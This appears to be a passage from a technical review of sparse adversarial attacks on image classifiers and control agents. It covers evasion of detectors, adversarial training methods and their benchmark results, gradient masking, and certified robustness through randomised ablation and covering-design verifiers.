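For longer tasks, the attacker can begin with a mirror image of the true state, such as a pole leaning left instead of right. It then simulates how this false pole would respond to each of the agent's actions, and shows the agent the simulation. This attack is not at all sparse, since it can alter every observation by a large amount, but each frame follows naturally from the one before. A single false frame can break the sequence twice, when it appears and when the true frames return.

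Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained illusory attackers that allow slight inconsistencies, and tested them on four simulated control tasks. Their detector, trained on normal episodes, had a false alarm rate of 3%. It caught ordinary attacks almost every time but the trained illusory attacks only rarely. The comparison somewhat favours the illusory attacks, because the researchers adjusted $\epsilon$ to the detector's sensitivity in each task, while the ordinary attacks were not designed to avoid it.

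Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a pendulum. They usually recognised that something was wrong under ordinary attacks, but judged episodes with illusory attacks normal almost as often as unattacked ones. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

These attacks can hide their effects only in the observations that the attacker controls. In a pole-balancing task, a separate sensor could reveal that the real pole is falling while the agent sees a balanced one. A monitor could also watch for consequences, such as a collision or a sudden drop in reward, and so detect a single strike that crashes a car even if the altered frame went unnoticed. But many tasks give rewards late or rarely, and the damage may be done before the reward drops.

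## How well does adversarial training protect against sparse attacks?

A detector can raise an alarm, but it leaves the model as easy to fool as before. Adversarial training changes the model itself by attacking its training images and teaching it to classify the attacked versions correctly. With $N$ training images, and $S(x_i)$ for the set of perturbations allowed on image $x_i$, the aim is to solve

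$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\delta_i \in S(x_i)} J(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta).$$

The attacker tries to maximize the loss (the inner problem), and the trainer adjusts the model's parameters to minimize that maximum (the outer problem). In practice, the trainer runs an attack for a few steps on a small batch of images, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. An attack this short rarely finds the true maximum, so what the model learns depends both on which perturbations $S$ allows and on which of those the attack finds.

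### What the training set of perturbations leaves out

Many robust CIFAR-10 networks are trained against ℓ∞ attacks, which can change each color value in an image by up to 8/255. Adding 1/255 to every value is well within this limit but changes all 1,024 pixels, far more than a sparse attack with a 20-pixel budget allows. That sparse attack could instead turn a black pixel white, a change almost 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. Both attacks allow only changes that affect at most 20 pixels and shift each value by at most 8/255.

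The usual ℓ2 training budget of 0.5 also rules out turning a black pixel white, since changing three channels by 1 each gives a Euclidean length of 1.73. An ℓ1 budget of 12 allows four black pixels to be turned white. Of the three standard kinds of training, only ℓ1 training can therefore expose a network to full-sized pixel changes.

The choice of set also affects which parts of the input a network is sensitive to. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) found that ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10 makes the input gradient sparser, even at small budgets that barely affect accuracy. ℓ2 training didn't have this effect. This resembles the linear case, where the defence against ℓ∞ attacks can leave a few large weights for a sparse attacker to exploit.

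### Results with 20 changed pixels

*Sparse-PGD* compared networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-10, allowing the attacker to change 20 pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a range where there were several networks of one kind. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all three attacks in Sparse-AutoAttack.

| Training | No attack | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | All three |
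|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks (4 networks) | 84.6–92.4 | 9.0–9.9 | 14.6–15.8 | 6.1–8.5 | 5.3–6.7 |
| Against ℓ2 attacks (4 networks) | 89.8–95.2 | 6.3–15.8 | 5.8–19.2 | 10.5–18.8 | 4.9–14.1 |
| Against ℓ1 attacks (2 networks) | 76.2–80.7 | 17.9–18.1 | 18.6–18.8 | 24.6–25.0 | 16.8–16.9 |
| Against PGD0 | 77.5 | 9.9 | 21.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Against PGD0, with TRADES | 90.0 | 27.3 | 37.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
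| Against Sparse-PGD (sAT) | 84.5 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| Against Sparse-PGD, with TRADES (sTRADES) | 89.8 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Training against dense attacks gives little protection against sparse ones. Of the three standard kinds, ℓ1 training protects best, as the comparison of the sets suggests, but ℓ1-trained networks are the least accurate without an attack. Their lead shrinks when the attacker can change fewer pixels. With 10 changed pixels, the best ℓ1-trained network kept 45.9% accuracy and the best ℓ2-trained one kept 43.8%. The ℓ2-trained network was 11 percentage points more accurate on clean images.

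ℓ2 training has no consistent advantage over ℓ∞ training. One training recipe gave 10.2% with ℓ2 attacks and 5.9% with ℓ∞ attacks on the same architecture, while another gave 4.9% and 6.7%.

The two networks trained against Sparse-PGD did far better than the rest. The TRADES version's clean accuracy was only about 4 points lower than with normal training.

### How the sparse training works

TRADES is a general method of adversarial training that separates accuracy from stability. If $f(x)$ stands for the class probabilities that the model outputs, the loss on one image is

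$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the clean image. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions on the clean and attacked images, weighted by $\beta$.

Suppose a model gives a blurry photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. If the attack shifts them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.08, and if it shifts them to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.58. Ordinary adversarial training would push the probability of "cat" on the attacked image towards 1, whereas the second term of TRADES only pushes it back towards 0.7, the model's prediction on the clean image.

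Both sAT and sTRADES run Sparse-PGD for 20 steps on every batch, with some changes to suit such short runs. One change is to let the attack perturb 120 pixels during training, although the network only has to withstand 20. With sTRADES, robust accuracy was 34.0% with a training budget of 20 pixels, 61.7% with 120, and 55.5% with 200. A larger budget probably helps because a short attack limited to 20 pixels often picks poor ones, while one that can change more pixels is more likely to include some that matter.

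Sparse-PGD also has two rules for updating the pixel colours, and the trainer picks one at random for each batch. Using only the projected gradient gave a robust accuracy of 41.5%, using only the unprojected one gave 39.4%, and switching between them every five passes through the data gave 51.5%. A network trained against only one rule may learn to resist just that rule. Finally, making the attack wait for 10 unchanged steps instead of 3 before it draws new pixels raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 61.7%. A poor choice in any one of these settings lowers robust accuracy by 10 to 28 points, so the result for sTRADES depends heavily on tuning.

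### When the gradients mislead the attacker

The sAT network kept about 75% accuracy under each of the gradient attacks, but just 36.2% under Sparse-RS, which uses only the model's scores. The gradient attacks must therefore have missed many perturbations that fool the network.

A network can resist gradient attacks because its gradients lead them away from the changes that would fool it, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose that brightening a pixel all the way to white would fool a network, but that the loss dips slightly before it rises. A gradient attack would darken the pixel and might never reach white, whereas a random search could try white directly. Adversarial training can produce such a network because it only lowers the loss on the perturbations its own attack finds. The network can achieve that lower loss either by becoming robust or by developing gradients that lead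 the attack to harmless changes.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how misleading the gradients are. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of changing another pixel was −0.29 on sAT and −0.13 on sTRADES, so the changes predicted to be best tended to be worse than average. Setting new pixels to the colours indicated by the gradient improved the attack less often than setting them to random colours. But a negative correlation doesn't always protect a network. The correlation was −0.09 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, which gradient attacks still broke easily.

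Testing with only one attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. The TRADES network trained against PGD0 kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD0 but 4.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack. If it had been tested only with PGD0, it would have seemed almost as robust as sTRADES was under all three attacks.

Random search alone isn't a reliable test either. It left about 25% of images correctly classified on the ℓ1-trained networks, while the projected version of Sparse-PGD left about 18%. Tests of sparse robustness therefore need attacks that fail for different reasons.

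Even the three attacks in Sparse-AutoAttack miss some perturbations. GRS, a newer search that uses gradients to propose changes and the loss to decide which to accept, lowered the robust accuracy of sTRADES from 61.3% to 58.0% on 2,000 test images. Robust accuracy against GRS and Sparse-AutoAttack combined was 56.3% for sTRADES and 31.9% for sAT. It is unclear why GRS did better than Sparse-RS on sTRADES, where the measured gradients seem to be misleading, but replacing GRS's gradient-based choices with random ones weakened it.

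Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that existing benchmarks don't cover sparse robustness, and they provide one that covers four norms. Their sparse test combines three gradient-based attacks, including σ-zero. The combination scored at least 0.98 on the AttackBench scale against networks that weren't used to design it, including sTRADES. That scale compares attacks only with others in the same pool, so the score can't reveal perturbations that all gradient-based attacks miss. The benchmark would be more convincing for networks like sTRADES if the pool included a random search.

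### Patches that fit within the pixel budget

The patch tests in *Sparse-PGD* suggest that the true robustness of these networks is much lower than the 20-pixel test measured. An attacker who could place two 3 by 3 patches anywhere in the image reduced the accuracy of sTRADES to 46.7%. Two such patches cover at most 18 pixels, so a 20-pixel budget also allows all of these perturbations. The robust accuracy of sTRADES at 20 pixels can therefore be at most 46.7%, which is 15 points below the figure from the 20-pixel test. The paper instead presents the patch result as a limit on how well training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of attack.

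The gap is much larger on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where sAT kept 61.2% accuracy when the attacker could change 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when it could place two 10 by 10 patches, which also cover at most 200 pixels. These comparisons assume that both tests used the same networks, as the matching architectures and clean accuracies suggest.

An attacker has far fewer possible patches to search than combinations of scattered pixels, which may make successful patches easier to find. But the patch attack also adjusted colours in steps one-twentieth the size of those in the scattered-pixel attack, so the smaller search space may not be the whole explanation.

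The networks trained against dense attacks weren't tested against the patch attacks, and their results might fall too. This makes the ordering in the main table less certain, although sTRADES would have to lose much more than 15 points to drop to the level of the ℓ1-trained networks.

A defender worried about stickers does better to train on patches directly. The table gives accuracy under the combined patch attack, in percent.

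| Images and attack | Normal training | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on these patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two 3 by 3 patches | 1.7 | 46.7 | 72.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5 by 5 patch | 1.7 | 26.7 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet subset, two 10 by 10 patches | 4.0 | 10.0 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet subset, one 14 by 14 patch | 1.7 | 14.6 | 39.6 |

### Why faster training collapses

Twenty attack steps per batch make training slow. On one graphics card, sTRADES took five and a half hours for a small CIFAR-10 network, and sAT took 325 hours on the ImageNet subset. Sparse-RS does the most damage to these networks, and training against it would avoid misleading gradients. But the attack needs thousands of queries per image to work well, which would make training even slower. When *Sparse-PGD* tried training with 20 queries per image, the resulting network had almost no robustness.

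Using one attack step instead of 20 makes adversarial training faster, but Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that it cut robust accuracy from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but stays vulnerable to stronger ones. One network trained this way correctly classified 77.5% of clean images but 90.4% of images perturbed by the one-step attack, perhaps because the perturbations had become clues to the right answer.

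With dense attacks, this failure often occurs because the one-step perturbations are the wrong size, and shrinking them can reveal errors that the full-sized versions miss. Zhong and colleagues tried several smaller sizes on the network above, and accuracy never fell below 69.1%, yet Sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to zero. The one-step attack must therefore have been perturbing the wrong pixels, which fixes that adjust perturbation size can't correct.

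Sparse training is also harder because its loss changes abruptly. Let $J^*$ be the loss under the worst allowed perturbation, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the worst perturbations for two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. For a network whose outputs and gradients change smoothly,

$$\|\nabla_\theta J^*(\theta_1)-\nabla_\theta J^*(\theta_2)\| \;\le\; a\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + b\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\| + c ,$$

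where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the network. As the two settings get closer, the first term shrinks to zero, but the second need not. A tiny update to the parameters can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one, so the direction of the next update may jump.

The loss gradient can jump further during adversarial training when two allowed perturbations can be further apart. With common CIFAR-10 training budgets, the greatest Euclidean distance between them is 1 for ℓ2 attacks, 3.5 for ℓ∞, 6.9 for ℓ1 and 26.8 for sparse attacks that can change any 120 pixels. These distances only set an upper limit on the jump, but Zhong and colleagues also measured the loss and found that it curved more sharply for sparse attacks than for the other three kinds, even when the attacker could change just one pixel.

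Twenty-step training can also have the problem. sAT stops attacking each image as soon as the network misclassifies it. Without this rule, training collapsed at 40 pixels and diverged at 120.

#### Smoothing the loss

Zhong and colleagues' remedy, Fast-LS-ℓ0, changes one-step sTRADES in two ways. It adds random noise to the training images, and it replaces each label with a running average that mixes the true label with the network's past predictions. These "soft" labels are less certain targets, so small changes in the parameters affect the loss less.

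Soft labels seem to matter most. They raised the accuracy of one-step sAT from 0.0% to 29.3%, whereas averaging the clean and adversarial losses gave only 2.6%. The table compares the complete method with 20-step training on CIFAR-10. Accuracies are in percent, for attacks that change 20 pixels.

| Training | Time | No attack | Stronger version of Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
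| sAT, 20 steps | 5 h 16 min | 84.5 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
| sTRADES, 20 steps | 5 h 30 min | 89.8 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| sTRADES with both additions, 20 steps | 5 h 22 min | 82.2 | 72.2 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Fast-LS-ℓ0, one step | 50 min | 82.5 | 67.2 | 65.4 | 63.0 |

Fast-LS-ℓ0 matches the robustness of ordinary sTRADES in less than a sixth of the time, but it loses 7 points of clean accuracy. Its gradients also seem to mislead attackers less. On this network, the stronger version of Sparse-PGD comes within about 4 points of the combined attack, compared with 20 points on sTRADES. The 63.0% robustness measured for Fast-LS-ℓ0 may therefore be more accurate than the 61.7% for sTRADES. A patch attack would be a good test of this, since one exposed a large error in the earlier figures.

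### Training against several kinds of attack

A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can enlarge $S$ to include both dense and sparse perturbations, and train on the worst perturbation that either attack finds. This requires running both attacks on every batch. The two defences can also conflict, as they do for linear models.

There is little evidence on how well adversarial training works when it combines a pixel budget with a dense attack. Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robust networks, but none had been trained on both at once. Two had been trained on sparse attacks, and one on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. In their tests, the network trained on three norms and one trained on ℓ∞ alone switched rank as the ℓ2 budget grew. A test at a single budget can therefore mislead readers about which kind of training is better, even within one norm.

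Duhme and colleagues are more optimistic about mixed training. They adapted nine network architectures to four image datasets, with and without adversarial training. The adversarial training attacked three quarters of each batch, with a norm chosen at random between ℓ1 and ℓ2 for each attack. The researchers then attacked the networks with ℓ1 or nearly ℓ1 budgets and counted the changed pixels. After adversarial training, the attacks generally changed a larger share of the image, and almost all of it for the transformers. The researchers conclude that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks.

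The experiment shows that these attacks became less sparse, but it doesn't show that few-pixel attacks stopped working. None of the attacks had a limit on the number of pixels they could change. An attack that changes pixels across the whole image may have missed a 20-pixel perturbation that would also have worked.

The budgets also differed. Duhme and colleagues chose each one to cut accuracy to a third, so a more robust network was generally attacked with a larger budget. An attack has to change more colour values to use up a larger ℓ1 budget, so some of the extra changed pixels may come from the budget rather than from any special resistance to sparse attacks. In the 20-pixel tests, which limited the number of changed pixels directly, training against ℓ1 attacks did help, but the networks still failed on more than four fifths of the images.

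## How many changed pixels can be proved harmless?

An attack can only lower the estimate of a network's robustness, as the patch tests did for sTRADES. A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, because it rules out every attack within the budget, including ones not yet invented.

Deng and colleagues tested a digit-recognition network with 1,000 neurons on 100 images that it classified correctly. For 30 of the images, an attack found a way to change the classification by altering at most five pixels. For 61 others, their verifier proved that no such change exists. The remaining nine are undecided, so robust accuracy on these images is between 61% and 70%.

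Researchers obtain such proofs in two ways. They can replace the network with a vote over many partial copies of the image, which makes the proof short but changes the classifier, or they can analyse the original network, which takes far more computation.

### Voting on fragments of an image

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, took the first approach. Their method makes thousands of copies of a $d$-pixel image, each of which keeps $k$ randomly chosen pixels and blanks out the rest. A base classifier trained on such copies labels each one, and the method returns the most common label. An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the copies that keep at least one of them.

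A blank pixel has to differ from every real colour, or the base classifier could mistake it for a black or grey one. Levine and Feizi therefore store each grey value $s$ as the pair $(s, 1-s)$, so that black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0). They use (0, 0) for a blank.

The proof only requires counting. There are $\binom{d}{k}$ equally likely ways to choose the pixels that a copy shows. If the attacker has changed $\rho$ pixels, $\binom{d-\rho}{k}$ of those choices avoid all of them. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed pixel is therefore

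$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-\rho}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}} .$$

A copy that avoids the changed pixels is the same before and after the attack, so its vote stays the same. In the worst case, every other copy that voted for the correct class switches to a different one. If $p$ is the correct class's share of the vote over all possible copies, its share after the attack is at least $p-\Delta$. The class is certain to win if it still has more than half the vote, so the condition is

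$$p > \tfrac12 + \Delta .$$

An image of five pixels has 10 possible copies that each show two pixels. Any given pixel appears in four of them, so $\Delta$ is 0.4 for an attacker who changes one pixel. If all 10 copies vote for the correct class, that class keeps at least six votes after the attack and wins. If only nine do, it may be left with five, which isn't a majority.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With 45 shown and eight changed, $\Delta$ is about 0.38, so the correct class needs more than 88% of the vote. With 12 changed, $\Delta$ is above one half, and even a unanimous vote is not enough to certify the prediction. The method can therefore never certify against more than 11 changed pixels at this setting, however good the base classifier is. But the argument doesn't depend on the type of network, its size or the colours the attacker picks.

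Blanking the hidden pixels gives much larger certificates than filling them with random values, which Lee and colleagues did in work published around the same time. Their median certificate was 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour value on ImageNet, compared with 8 and 16 whole pixels for Levine and Feizi, who blanked the pixels. A classifier can't tell which pixels in a randomly filled copy are genuine. Levine and Feizi calculated that, for an ImageNet-sized image, a blanked copy carries more than twice as much information about the original as a randomly filled copy that supports the same certificate.

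### The price in accuracy and computation

Showing the base classifier fewer pixels makes $\Delta$ smaller, but the classifier makes more mistakes. With five pixels shown, a unanimous vote on an MNIST digit would certify about 100 changed pixels, but the classifier's accuracy is 32%. In the table, the median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels proved harmless for at least half of the test images, counting misclassified images as failures.

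| Images | Pixels shown | Share of the image | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 2.6% | 90.3% | 3 pixels |
| MNIST | 45 | 5.7% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| MNIST | 100 | 12.8% | 98.8% | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 2.4% | 68.4% | 6 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 7.3% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 14.6% | 85.2% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 500 | 1.0% | 52.8% | 0 pixels |
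| ImageNet | 1,000 | 2.0% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 4.0% | 62.5% | 11 pixels |

At the settings with the largest certificates, the vote lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points on MNIST and about 15 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some of the loss on CIFAR-10 comes from overfitting. With 75 pixels shown, the base classifier labelled 99% of the ablated training images correctly but only 74% of the ablated test images, although it almost never received the same fragment twice.

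The ImageNet medians are low mainly because the classifier gets so many images wrong. Among the images it certified for the correct class with 1,000 pixels shown, the median certificate was 33 pixels. By the formula, even a unanimous vote can certify at most 34 pixels at that setting, so on many images the counting argument limits the certificate more than the base classifier does.

The base classifier can't be run on every possible copy, so the certificates are estimated from samples. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies to find the likely winner and another 10,000 to put a lower limit on its share of the vote. They set the confidence at 95%, so the certificate for any one image has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. When they repeated the main MNIST and ImageNet experiments with about ten times as many copies and 99.9% confidence, the medians didn't change. The classifier's ordinary predictions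 also come from a sample, and it abstains when the vote is too close to determine a winner.

The proof covers only the vote, not the base classifier on its own. Someone who already runs an image classifier can't use randomised ablation to find out how robust it is. To get the guarantee, they would have to replace the classifier with the vote, accept the lower accuracy, and run a network thousands of times for every image.

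Levine and Feizi also attacked the voting classifier with a black-box method. On 275 MNIST digits, the attack needed to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with a reported 9 for an ordinary network. The smallest successful attack on a typical digit therefore changes between 9 and 31 pixels.

### Tighter and deterministic votes

Requiring a majority is stricter than necessary when the other votes are split among many classes. An attack can take at most $\Delta$ from the top class and give at most $\Delta$ to the runner-up, so the top class also stays on top if it leads by more than $2\Delta$. With $\Delta$ at 0.38, a class with 80% of the vote fails the majority test but passes this one if no other class has more than 2%, because its lead of at least 0.78 exceeds 0.76.

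*Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) refined this second test and proved that it can't be improved without using more information about the base classifier. With more changed pixels than the test certifies, an attack would defeat some base classifier with the same vote shares, or at least bring it to a tie. The refinement made a negligible difference in practice, but a better statistical estimate of the vote shares raised the proportion of images with a certificate for the correct class. With five changed pixels and 99.9% confidence, that proportion rose from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet.

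The same paper also certifies lists of labels, such as the three most likely labels that a service shows. It proves that changing five pixels cannot remove the correct label from a three-label list for 78.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of ImageNet images.

Using a fixed set of copies removes the sampling error. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional $\ell_p$ Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) describes a deterministic version of ablation that runs much faster than the randomised version and gives exact but somewhat weaker certificates. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) develops a related method, feature partition aggregation, which divides the features among a set of smaller models.

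Suppose 56 models each receive a separate set of 14 pixels from an MNIST digit, so each changed pixel can alter only one vote. If 48 models vote for the correct class and eight for another, an attacker who changes 19 pixels can at best bring the score to 29 to 27. This proves, with no chance of error, that changing 19 pixels cannot change the prediction.

### Covering trillions of pixel sets

Exact verification does not change the network. For a given image, the verifier must show that the margin stays positive whichever pixels the attacker picks and whatever values the attacker gives them.

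Existing tools for dense attacks can handle the values. Given a fixed set of pixels, such a tool lets each one take any valid value, keeps the other pixels unchanged, and computes limits on every neuron's output, layer by layer. If the resulting lower limit on the margin is positive, no change to those pixels can fool the network. The limits are wider than the true ranges, so a negative lower limit doesn't show whether an attack exists.

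The task is so large because there are so many ways to choose the pixels. One MNIST digit has 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and a tool that checked a thousand sets per second would need 77 years to check them all.

A proof for a large set of pixels also covers every smaller set inside it. If a tool proves that 40 pixels are harmless even when all 40 change at once, it has also proved this for the 658,008 sets of five among them. The verifier therefore needs a collection of large sets such that every possible set of five lies inside at least one of them. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design, and its sets blocks.

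In a seven-pixel image, for example, an attacker who can change two pixels has 21 pairs to choose from. The blocks {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7} and {3,5,6} contain every pair exactly once, so seven proofs, one per block, cover all 21 pairs.

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen built the verifier Calzone on this idea in 2023. For a budget of five pixels, it works as follows:

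1. Cover the whole image with blocks of one size, and try to prove each block harmless.
2. Replace each block that fails with smaller blocks that contain every set of five pixels within it, and try again.
3. If a block of just five pixels fails, pass it to a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver. The solver is slow, but it either finds an adversarial perturbation or proves that there is none.

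Larger blocks cover more sets, but their proofs fail more often. Calzone therefore tests a sample of blocks of each size, records how often the proofs succeed and how long they take, and calculates which sequence of sizes should finish soonest.

CoVerD, the verifier introduced in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), improves the first step. It allows blocks of different sizes in the same covering. Before choosing a covering, it estimates how much computation each of several candidates would take. The hardest cases still take hours, and CoVerD sometimes calls its bounding tool a million times for a single image.

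### The smallest convex set around a sparse attack

Both verifiers do some unnecessary work because they let all the pixels in a block change together. For a block of 100 pixels, they have to prove that changing all 100 at once is harmless, even though the attacker can change only five.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, worked out how much of this waste a bounding tool can avoid. Such tools bound each neuron with linear functions, and a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. For a greyscale image and a budget of $t$ pixels, they proved that the convex hull consists of all valid images that satisfy

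$$\sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{r_i} \le t ,$$

where $r_i$ is the furthest that pixel $i$ can move in the direction of its change. A pixel with a value of 0.2 can rise by 0.8, so raising it to 0.6 counts as half a change. This is a stretched version of an ℓ1 budget, combined with the limits of the valid range.

The tool finds the minimum of a linear function over this set by adding up the $t$ most harmful contributions, as an attacker of a linear model would. In the paper's worked example, a neuron has a value of 3.95 on the original image. The attacker can change two of three pixels, which can individually lower that value by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. The table compares the resulting bound with those from two looser sets.

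| Changes the tool allows for | Largest fall | Lower bound on the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Any two pixels (the convex hull) | 3 + 11.55 = 14.55 | −10.6 |
| All three pixels | 1.4 + 3 + 11.55 = 15.95 | −12.0 |
| The stretched ℓ1 budget without the valid range | 2 × 11.55 = 23.1 | −19.15 |

In an image with many pixels, the last set has almost exactly the same volume as the convex hull. Its bounds are much worse because it has a few long, sharp corners, where the whole budget is spent on pushing a single pixel's value far outside the valid range.

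Even the tightest of these bounds isn't enough on its own. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied it to whole images with a budget of one pixel, it certified no images on four of eight networks, although an exact verifier had proved most of those images robust. The bound is much more useful inside CoVerD, where it allows larger blocks to be verified. On CoVerD's hardest robust cases, it made verification between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

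### FocusBranch

CoVerD looks for blocks that contain all the changed pixels. FocusBranch, Deng and colleagues' verifier, also uses sets that contain only some of them. Each of its subproblems consists of a focus set of pixels and a limit on how many changed pixels may lie outside that set.

Suppose an image has eight pixels, the attacker can change four, and the subproblem allows at most two changes outside the focus set {1,3,7,8}. The subproblem includes an attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, which changes two pixels outside the set, but not an attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changes three.

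The limit makes the bound tighter. Suppose that, in a linear model, changing pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 can lower the margin by 5, 4, 3 and 3, and changing pixels 1 and 7 can lower it by 1 each. Without the limit, the worst four-pixel attack lowers the margin by 15. With the limit, at least two of the four changes must fall inside the focus set, so the worst attack changes pixels 1, 2, 4 and 7 and lowers the margin by 11. If the margin starts at 12, it stays positive, so the verifier can prove that no attack within the limit changes the prediction.

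When a proof fails, FocusBranch splits the subproblem in one of two ways. It can shrink the focus set with a covering design. In the example, it would replace {1,3,7,8} with {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8}, which contain every pair from the original set, and keep the limit of two changes outside. Once the focus set is down to two pixels, say {1,3}, it instead adds a third pixel and allows only one change outside, which gives six new subproblems, one for each pixel it could add. If the focus set reaches the full budget and the proof still fails, FocusBranch uses the MILP solver to decide the subproblem.

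If FocusBranch proves that an MNIST digit is safe from every five-pixel attack that includes a particular focus set of two pixels, that proof covers about 79 million sets of five pixels. The image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, so in the best case that many proofs would cover all 2.4 trillion sets of five. Before starting, FocusBranch tries a sample of subproblems to estimate whether to begin with small focus sets or with large blocks like CoVerD's.

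#### How much it can prove

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They report results as a share of candidates, which are images that the network classifies correctly and for which no known adversarial perturbation fits within the budget. To find and remove vulnerable images, they used σ-zero for the two greyscale datasets and earlier published results for CIFAR-10.

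With a budget of five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of candidates on six fully connected networks and 85.9% on five convolutional ones. The best earlier tool, CoVerD with the convex-hull bound, verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively. The original CoVerD verified one of the 421 fully connected candidates and 99 of the 319 convolutional ones.

| Changed pixels | Candidates | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by CoVerD with the convex-hull bound |
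|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 740 | 86.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 | 646 | 56.8% | 20.3% |

Each tool had 30 minutes per image. Earlier tests of CoVerD allowed five hours on eight graphics cards, so it would probably have verified more with its usual limit. FocusBranch also processes many subproblems at once on the graphics card, which CoVerD can't do. This explains much of FocusBranch's advantage on convolutional networks, where it rarely starts with small focus sets. On one fully connected network, both ways of splitting helped. FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 candidates using both, 56 using only covering designs and 49 only by adding pixels.

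Training can also make a network easier to verify without making it much harder to attack. Deng and colleagues further trained a fully connected MNIST network with a method designed to help ℓ0 proofs. At five pixels, candidates rose only from 68 to 70 out of 100 images, while proofs rose from 47 to 61. At six pixels, candidates rose from 59 to 60 and proofs from 13 to 29. A network with few proofs may therefore be about as robust as one with many, but harder to analyse.

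### How far the proofs reach

The networks in the five-pixel tests had between 384 and 4,504 neurons. Deng and colleagues also tested a larger MNIST network, with 34,688 neurons, but on only ten images and with three changed pixels. FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates with a limit of an hour each, and took 13 minutes on average. It verified four of five on a CIFAR-10 network, also with three changed pixels.

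Attacks work on much larger images. σ-zero fools ImageNet networks with 150,528 input values in a few seconds per image, and the standard pixel tests on those networks allow 50 changes. Proofs are harder at this size because a 224 by 224 image has about 2.6 × 10²¹ sets of five pixels, a billion times as many as an MNIST digit, and each bound takes longer to compute and is looser in a deeper network. Deng and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds on the neurons would help FocusBranch scale, since it can use any improvement in them.

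Randomised ablation already works at ImageNet scale because the computation it needs depends on the number of ablated copies of the image it classifies, not on the number of pixel sets an attacker could change. An operator of a large image classifier can now get a guarantee against changes to five or even 30 pixels on many images, but only by replacing the classifier with a slower and less accurate vote over those copies.

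## Must a classifier be vulnerable to changes in a few features?

A certificate covers one model and one image, so it can't show whether sparse attacks succeed because nobody has found the right model yet or because no classifier could resist them. Several mathematical arguments support the second explanation, but each relies on assumptions about the classifier or the data.

### Twenty hyperplanes and two features

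*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) begins with a simplified classifier built from hyperplanes. A hyperplane is the set of inputs at which some linear expression equals zero, so it cuts the input space in two. Twenty hyperplanes can cut a 250-dimensional space into about a million cells, each with its own pattern of plus and minus signs for the twenty expressions. The classifier assigns a label to each cell.

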